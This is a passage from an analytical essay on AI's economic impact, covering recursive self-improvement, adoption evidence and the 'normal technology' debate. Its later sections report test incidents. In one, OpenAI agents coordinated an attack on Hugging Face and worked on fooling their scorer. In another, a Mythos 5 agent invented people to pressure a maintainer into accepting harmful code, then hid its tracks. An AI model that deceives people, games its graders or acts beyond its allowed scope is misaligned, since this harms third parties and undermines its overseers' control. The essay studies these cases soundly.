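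Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and traces the dispute to different beliefs about how widely applicable AI will be. According to the post, Jones assumes a fixed list of tasks, a σ of 0.2 and automation of about 2% a year, based on a century of data. At that rate, half the tasks people do today would still need people in about 34 years. At 20% a year, automation would reach that point in about three years.

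If the breadth claim is right and a system can learn unfamiliar tasks by itself, the supply of engineers no longer limits how many tasks firms can automate each year. But if the system lacks even a few abilities that many tasks require, those tasks could hold back the economy for as long as Jones expects.

The assumption of a fixed list of tasks is harder to assess. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way to do an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor. This keeps the model simple, but it leaves little room for AI to create new kinds of work.

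### Whether AI research can feed on itself

The loop between machines and ideas could be shortest in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether progress could keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They show that even complete automation of research wouldn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected from machines that design better machines, because discoveries may become harder to make.

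Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, matching GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, took 700 times less training time by 2026. Efficiency affects further progress in two ways, and the model adds them up:

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it improves and *C* is AI capability. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first item in its subscript changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term represents whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The second represents the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps improve the algorithms.

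Progress accelerates by itself if $\mathcal{E}$ is above 1. Suppose efficiency takes a year to double the first time. If $\mathcal{E}$ stays at 0.5, the next two doublings take about 1.4 and 2 years, and progress slows. If it stays at 1.5, they take about 0.7 and 0.5 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three and a half years. In reality $\mathcal{E}$ would change, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

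Cunningham and colleagues estimated where AI research stands by measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines capability into a single score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while research effort, which combines staff and computing power, also tripled. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Progress could keep its pace without more people or chips only if those 7 points alone tripled research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

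The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

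The loop may be weaker than this estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up experiments that are waiting for chips. If staff account for a third of research costs, as in one estimate they cite, making staff four times as productive would multiply total research effort by only about 1.6, an increase of 3% per point.

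Other uncertainties make self-sustaining acceleration look more likely. The 9% is an average, and if the whole gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. The threshold may also be too high. One estimate puts the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The finding that AI research hasn't reached a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore plausible but far from certain.

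Rapid progress would not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. When organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is.

Gaps in ability could stop such a loop, much as negotiation held back the law firm. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, each of which initially uses half the computing power. If AI makes only one step more efficient, overall efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less with inventing new designs. They therefore think an acceleration limited to software, mathematics and similar fields is more likely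 in the near term than one that reaches the whole economy. It would spread further only if narrow progress led to broader abilities, for instance if it produced a way to learn from far fewer examples.

Revenue from AI can help accelerate progress when the research feedback loop is too weak to do so by itself. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI better still. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek worked out how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply their method. If the research loop contributes 0.6 and two economic loops contribute 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even though none of the three loops could sustain it alone. A forecaster who looks only at research inside the laboratories could therefore miss the acceleration.

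### Evidence that would favour each kind of model

A model can't show which analogy is right, because the analogy determines the numbers economists put into the model. The two versions of Jones and Tonetti's model both draw on the past few decades of American growth, but each treats a different part of that period as typical. Economists need evidence from outside the model to determine which part AI resembles.

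A rise in national productivity wouldn't be enough to show that AI differs in kind from a tool like electricity, since factory productivity also surged after electrification. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* interprets revised American figures from March 2026 as showing signs of gains from AI. If AI is responsible, Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low, because a gain of less than 0.07% a year would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

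More detailed observations would help to distinguish between these models. Models like Acemoglu's would gain support if each new use of AI continued to need its own project and the savings were close to what task-by-task studies predict. Bottleneck models would gain support if firms that automated one step soon stopped seeing further benefits and spending shifted towards the steps that people still do. Models in which AI replaces workers would gain support if the number of tasks that need people, including newly created tasks, fell sharply and stayed down.

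The most direct test of the analogy between AI and an inventor would be to hold a laboratory's staff and computing power constant for a year or two and see whether its progress still accelerated. Competition makes laboratories unlikely to do this. A cheaper experiment, close to one that Cunningham and colleagues propose, would give some research teams a new model and others its predecessor, with the same computing budget for both. If the newer model scored one point higher on Epoch's index but increased the amount of research completed by much less than 15%, that would suggest that progress still depends on adding people and chips.

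## What the use of AI so far shows

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case for expecting AI to follow electricity's path. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't expect technical progress to stall. They argue that the economy would take decades to change even if AI improved very quickly, so data on who uses AI and what they get from it are a better test of the argument than benchmarks.

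### Why they expect decades

The essay distinguishes between invention, products and diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into two stages and gives every stage its own measure and obstacles.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | Unreliable results; fitting the product to each use |
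| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; caution about safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised services | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

A model can pass the bar exam years before a law firm has a product it can rely on, because legal work is different from answering exam questions. The delay is longer where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think caution is often justified. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

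Slow adoption can also slow invention. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to be safe enough for real roads before it could collect the data to improve the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, this would mean that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. But the article also raises the possibility that an AI that became extremely good at programming might pick up general skills that let it advance in other areas with little feedback, which would confirm the breadth claim.

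Narayanan and Kapoor say little about AI that improves itself, because they think the main obstacles are outside the technology itself. In a guide published on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, they give the example of air traffic control. It still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everybody can see the harm done by the delay in replacing it, and a cleverer program wouldn't fix that delay. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

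### Results that would count against them

The guide calls the core of the thesis almost tautological. Technologies have their effects when people use them, and few would deny that. But the authors also make predictions that can fail, and Narayanan committed himself to several more in an interview with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), discuss what would change his mind. Together, the guide and the interview offer these tests:

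- The world of 2027 should look much like that of 2025.
- AI should not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
- Skills for the real world should need practice in the real world. If developers produced a good self-driving system or wedding planner almost entirely in a laboratory, that would count against him.
- Reliability should remain hard to buy. Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a dependable shopping agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell.
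- AI companies should not be handing their systems broad authority over purchasing, large sums of money and the leadership of teams.

Cotra then asked him about a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He answered that this "would definitely be a big shift", and that overcoming half a dozen barriers within a year or two, even for one application, would significantly change his evaluation. So he did make the often-repeated remark, but Cotra supplied the example.

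Agents now attempt such errands, but Narayanan and his critics could easily disagree about whether the agents do so reliably enough. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still defending the thesis, though they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no help.

The prediction about persuasion has fared worst. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This isn't quite persuasion against the donors' interests, since many donors are glad to have given money away. The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI in the first half of 2026, although the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line showed AI catching up by mid-2027.

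### Cautious users and bold ones

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superhuman systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It argues that they studied the most cautious users, whereas the boldest will set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and specialists to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

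They attribute this speed to generality. People can consult a language model much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, so nobody has to build a new tool for each use. They also doubt that learning from experience must be slow, since some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. They care most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories have few regulations to satisfy and plenty of staff who know how to use AI, so slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't delay adoption in the laboratories.

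Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in their guide by saying that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that millions of people can have access to a feature without using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Surveys can produce figures as far apart as 76% and 12% because "use" may mean anything from one question a year to a daily habit.

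Reasoning models are weaker evidence of slow adoption than the guide suggests. The guide itself reports that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to reason at length. One product update removed what had looked like an obstacle of slow-changing human habit, and users didn't have to learn anything. Electrification was different, because a power company could not rearrange the machines in its customers' factories overnight.

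In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the car transformed transport without changing how baristas make coffee, whereas a fully general machine could do every job, including any new jobs it created. If AI does everything better than people, and whoever does a job better ends up doing it, people will keep only the jobs that customers want a human to do. The premise that whoever does a job better ends up doing it needs more support. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where AI's advantage is greatest and may leave other work to people. The argument also gives no date, so it is compatible with a forecast that the change will take decades.

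*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that slow adoption reflects the institutions far more than the technology they are adopting. The objection is fair, because AI could differ in kind from electricity and still take decades to spread. Slow diffusion would refute forecasts of sudden economic change, but not the breadth claim.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds that the economy so far suggests AI is a normal technology. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages rose even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because it develops abilities that its makers don't foresee. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can do harm. Their argument about misuse is therefore a separate one, about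 whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Accepting their timetable for the economy is no reason to worry less about crime or sabotage.

### How far AI has spread

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, and charts of its growth became the standard evidence of rapid adoption. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss such charts, arguing that curious people will try anything with enough publicity, and say that ChatGPT had apparently only reached 200 million users a year later. That comparison stops too early, because 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by July 2025, two months before the guide appeared. This figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues that drew on OpenAI's records. These users sent 18 billion messages a week, fewer than four a day each, and more than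 70% of the messages had nothing to do with paid work.

American firms have been slower to adopt AI. The share using it rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys, a series discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT's release. After Edison's first power stations opened, it took 37 years for electric motors to supply half of the power for American factory machinery.

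The two figures measure different things, though. A firm can count as an adopter if one employee uses a chatbot, whereas the statistics on motors counted horsepower. Hours of work are a closer equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, about sixteen years after factories first used them. Generative AI reached a similar point less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so its early spread has been faster by either measure.

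Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to comparing AI with personal computers, which only 20% of people had adopted three years after the first mass-market product. They point out that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. But for a forecaster, the low price is part of what makes AI different. It explains why AI adoption started faster, and it gives no reason to expect AI to follow the same timetable as computers.

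Revenue has grown faster still. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. Even using the lower OpenAI figure, the two companies' combined total of about $105 billion shows that customers will pay for AI, though that is only about a thousandth of the world's economic output.

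### From use to output

AI's effects on finished work are much smaller. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

The bottlenecks that economists put in their models could explain most of this. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, developers can release 30% more software. (This treats the largest rise in activity as typical, so coding's true share may be different.) Bottlenecks don't explain why downloads stayed flat, but users' limited time for new programs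 might, or the extra releases may have been minor ones that few people wanted.

Profits show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and the question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose gain grew from $1 million to $100 million would count once in both years.

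Profits can also stay flat while customers benefit. If every accounting firm halves its costs with the same software, competition may force them all to cut their fees. In other cases nobody benefits much. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of legal services, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more arguments. The lawyers would be more productive if measured by the number of documents they produce, but the court would still decide only one case.

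The figures for users, spending and output disagree because each measures a different stage between investment in AI and higher output. A user may spend only minutes a week on AI, and the hours saved may come from a step that wasn't delaying anything. Time saved at home doesn't appear in productivity statistics. Spending can rise before results do, since companies pay for experiments and build data centres for demand they expect later. Data centres count towards national output as investment even before anyone benefits from them. In the survey of August 2024, 40% of adults had used the technology, but the estimated increase in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%. That range is equivalent to assuming that people are about 25% more productive while they use AI.

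### Resemblances to electrification

Many companies seem to be using AI the way the first electric factories used motors, to speed up one part of a process while leaving the rest alone. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the parts AI takes over are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already made them efficient. Suppliers are helping customers adapt, as the Detroit Edison Company did in 1905. OpenAI sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. It wouldn't need to send them if the model could do all of the adapting.

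Radiology is another case in which jobs changed more slowly than the technology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. By June 2025 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, rather than attributing this to any particular ability that radiologists have and AI lacks. But most of the models Mayo used were built for particular kinds of image, so this history is better evidence about specialised AI than about general models.

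Unlike electricity, a new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, without new wiring or machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later changed their minds. People once had years to get used to a technology before they could afford it, but now they have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

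A larger difference would appear if AI could find and remove the obstacles to its own use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this as the main hope of those who expect rapid diffusion. They think a highly capable system could adapt itself to an organisation and learn on the job, so productivity figures from today's systems would be no guide to its effects. The data on firms can't refute that forecast, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet, but they do show that current AI hasn't eliminated the old delays.

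Narayanan expects people to keep much of the user's role. He predicts that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he discusses an economy in which AI has automated every task that people can specify precisely. Somebody would still have to write the specifications, unless AI could do that too.

### AI's share of AI research

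AI companies are the best place to look for a machine doing an inventor's work, because they have the newest models, expert users and a strong reason to automate. But most of the evidence about these companies comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work the AI had led. The company also looked for an effect on its rate of progress and found no sustained doubling.

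Those findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, people took as long as before over the remaining 74%, and each project needed both parts, the pace would rise by only 35%. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The lack of a doubling therefore doesn't show that Claude's contribution was small, though it does show that automating a quarter of the work is a long way from an intelligence explosion.

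A rising share can also exaggerate how much work a machine has taken over. Suppose researchers still carry out their usual 74 projects a month, but also have AI lead another 26 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 26% of the projects but has replaced none of the researchers' work. A share weighted by the importance of the work would be harder to inflate.

Even so, the growth is relevant to Narayanan's own test. He told Cotra that if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly gaining broad authority, at the level of team leaders, it would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Leading research projects under supervision is a step in that direction, but it doesn't include moving large sums of money or deciding what to buy. The speed of the rise also doesn't settle his dispute with the AI Futures Project. His essay predicts that automation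 will increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project replies that its own forecast has no jumps either, only a very steep curve, and that steep change can be dangerous even when it is continuous.

OpenAI made a more modest claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system would take over much of a junior researcher's labour, but people still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

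When a company credits a result to AI, it can be hard to tell how much people contributed. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't said how many attempts the prompt took, or released the agents' code so that others could check whether it was copied from existing systems. An earlier run had apparently involved cheating, after which Google's staff added safeguards and started again. The final run may have needed no corrections from people, but much of the human work came before it.

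Independent tests are rarer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

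Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and newer models have appeared since. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone else, but they may also have preferred their own approaches. Experts also reject much human research, so a fair comparison would include the first attempts of junior researchers. Still, the study separates two parts of the inventor's role that the companies' figures tend to combine. The agents could run experiments without human engineers, which no electric motor or earlier computer could do, but they didn't produce conclusions that the experts accepted.

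## What reported incidents add

During a test, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither a user nor anyone at OpenAI had decided on the attack. Later that month, agents in a British government test acted against real people and organisations. Less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, Altman told the G20 ministers that OpenAI supplies the engine and users decide what to do with it. That description fits electricity, since a power station has no influence over what its customers plug in. But if the agents chose intermediate steps that nobody had specified, they did something that electricity and most ordinary software cannot do.

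### The Hugging Face breach

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposedly isolated from the others and had a hacking task that an automated scorer would mark. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI let them investigate on its premises for six days.

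About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. One agent declined and described the activity as malicious in its written reasoning, according to the report's online edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not do what the task required. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer the scorer expected. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer and reject it if they had used the wrong method. Hundreds of agents then worked on a general method of fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this project and that its main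 purpose seems to have been learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around, so it is hard to see how anybody could have written such a plan into the system. The agents also organised themselves. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group.

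### The British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total, using seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
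|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to press a real maintainer into approving the code. After somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

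Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called the incident its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved aren't independent, so the table's rate of one in five isn't a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

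### What two cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that AI systems only take steps that people have laid out for them, but it can't show how often they take other steps.

Of the 1,200 agents that found the message board, 700 joined the attack. This doesn't show that most agents would join one, because OpenAI launched at least 20,000. The 700 were at most 3.5% of that total, though many of the others may never have had the opportunity. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed the agents onto the open internet, and it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every leading model the institute had recently tested for cheating did cheat. That finding also comes from tests, and it doesn't show how often each model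 cheated.

Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. If agents did something harmful in one run in 10,000, a test of 122 runs would miss it about 99% of the time, but a million runs would produce around 100 cases.

The reports don't establish that generality caused the behaviour either. To show that, researchers would have to give a narrow hacking program the same goal and access and see whether it acted differently. Training could be the more important cause. OpenAI describes one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, an internal model, as highly persistent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

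AISI is also unsure whether the Mythos agent, in its reasoning, treated its targets as real people or as characters in a fictional test. An agent that deceives only people it believes are fictional might behave better in ordinary use, but it could still deceive real people it mistook for characters.

### Faults of configuration

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. In this description, AISI is responsible for the attack and the agent is badly set up equipment. AISI's own account partly supports him. It had left internet access open, worded some tasks so that they seemed impossible within the rules, and given no instruction against manipulating people. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI had also set impossible tasks by mistake and failed to isolate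 its agents from one another.

Industrial accidents often start with small faults. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control room light made it appear closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow later argued that complicated, tightly linked systems inevitably have such accidents, because small faults combine in ways that nobody foresees.

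In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly between computers. It copied itself far more often than he had expected and disabled thousands of machines. Neither Morris nor the reactor's designers intended the outcome, so the fact that nobody intended the July attacks doesn't make AI different in kind.

If these were configuration faults, familiar remedies should work. AISI is introducing tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Its staff also stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people and organisations remain in control.

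### Routes that nobody specified

Morris's program spread by repeating steps that he had written, and it could not devise another route if an administrator closed the flaws it used. The Mythos agent did change its approach when it met resistance. It covered its tracks and considered, in its reasoning, carrying on under a new identity. Impossible tasks don't fully explain this behaviour, because agents also exceeded the test's scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. A gap in containment can be enough for such an agent to get out, whereas a machine that moves only when someone operates it would stay where it is.

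Cotra takes this side of the argument. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

Specialised technologies also choose their own steps. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen in a position its programmers never considered, and a satnav finds routes between places its programmers never visited. But the programmers specified which moves are legal and which roads exist. The agents in July had no comparable list of options, and their steps included writing software, inventing people and dividing work among hundreds of other agents.

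The argument from self-chosen steps therefore depends on the breadth claim. Engineers can inspect a known list of steps and remove the dangerous ones, but they can't write that list in advance for a system that can draw on many fields at once. The July incidents are evidence that the dangers of AI agents, unlike those of household wiring, aren't limited to a few known routes. This could still be a difference of degree, since a system's range of possible steps can widen gradually.

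The incidents also bear on the variety claim through instrumental convergence. Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* explains this as the theory that almost any capable system with a goal will adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. If that is right, forecasters can predict some goals of an unfamiliar general intelligence without knowing what it is good at.

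OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Mythos 5 both sought help from other agents and tried to hide what they had done, which fits the theory loosely. But all of them were language models doing hacking tasks, so the resemblance may come from similar training and work. And the agents in the British tests did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

### Domesticated plants and animals

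Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, defines a technology as anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes canals and dogs but not rivers or wolves. Engineers assemble a car from parts and can explain why each one is there. Nobody can do that for a horse, and Ruby groups AI with horses.

Animal breeders and AI developers both select for results without designing the mechanism that produces them. A breeder keeps the animals that behave well, and a developer's training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve. If the analogy holds, developers will also get traits they didn't ask for and will discover them only by watching how the model behaves. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone. Some of their descendants also had floppy ears and patchy coats, although a few of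 these traits may already have been present in farmed foxes. Similarly, training a model to persist with hard tasks might also make it more willing to break rules, which is one of the possibilities METR wants investigators to examine.

In *The Domestication Hypothesis*, the blogger daveshap more hopefully suggests that customers' choices might produce tame AI, much as people produced dogs without a specification by repeatedly feeding the friendlier wolves. This works only if those doing the selecting can detect the behaviour that matters. People notice when a dog bites, but an automated scorer registers only what it measures. If agents are rewarded for fooling a scorer during training, training will favour agents that fool scorers.

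The analogy also combines two separable properties: being bred rather than designed, and finding one's own way to a goal. Wheat is bred, as horses are, but it doesn't look for gaps in a fence. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's rules by hand, yet it chose moves they hadn't planned. So knowing how a system was made isn't enough to tell whether it will find its own way to a goal. The comparison with breeding doesn't separate general AI from specialised AI either, since spam filters also learn from examples.

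A horse's abilities also have fairly stable limits that people have known for thousands of years, and horses can't organise hundreds of other horses by written message. Dirt's essay *AI the animal* nevertheless presents dogs and cats as instructive examples of minds that people have shaped but don't fully understand. People have learned to live with such animals partly by making their keepers responsible for them. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. That rule would suit AI agents better than a wiring code does, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the harm will happen.

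### Markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with print, markets and bureaucracies instead. All of these compress large amounts of human knowledge into something people can use. A copper buyer, for example, needs to know only the price, not why a mine has closed. A language model compresses human writing, so someone who asks it for a cover letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

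This shared feature supports more specific predictions than "AI is the new electricity" does. Summaries leave things out. Central banks, for example, reduced the financial system to a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. For the same reason, models should be least reliable in rare or new situations. The analogy also predicts a struggle over money between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, presents the idea as an addition to the "normal technology" view, which allows for sweeping social change but gives little detail about what form it will take.

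On other questions, the comparison gives no clear answer. Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would introduce people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues use this disagreement to ask whether AI will make culture more uniform or more fragmented, and leave the question open.

Their March 2025 claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that more data and computing power won't change this, has held up less well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Shalizi (2025) describes them as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". This may be a fair description of a model that only produces text. But it doesn't fit an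 agent that responds to an obstacle by inventing people to put pressure on someone, and a forecast has to cover the whole agent, not just the model inside it.

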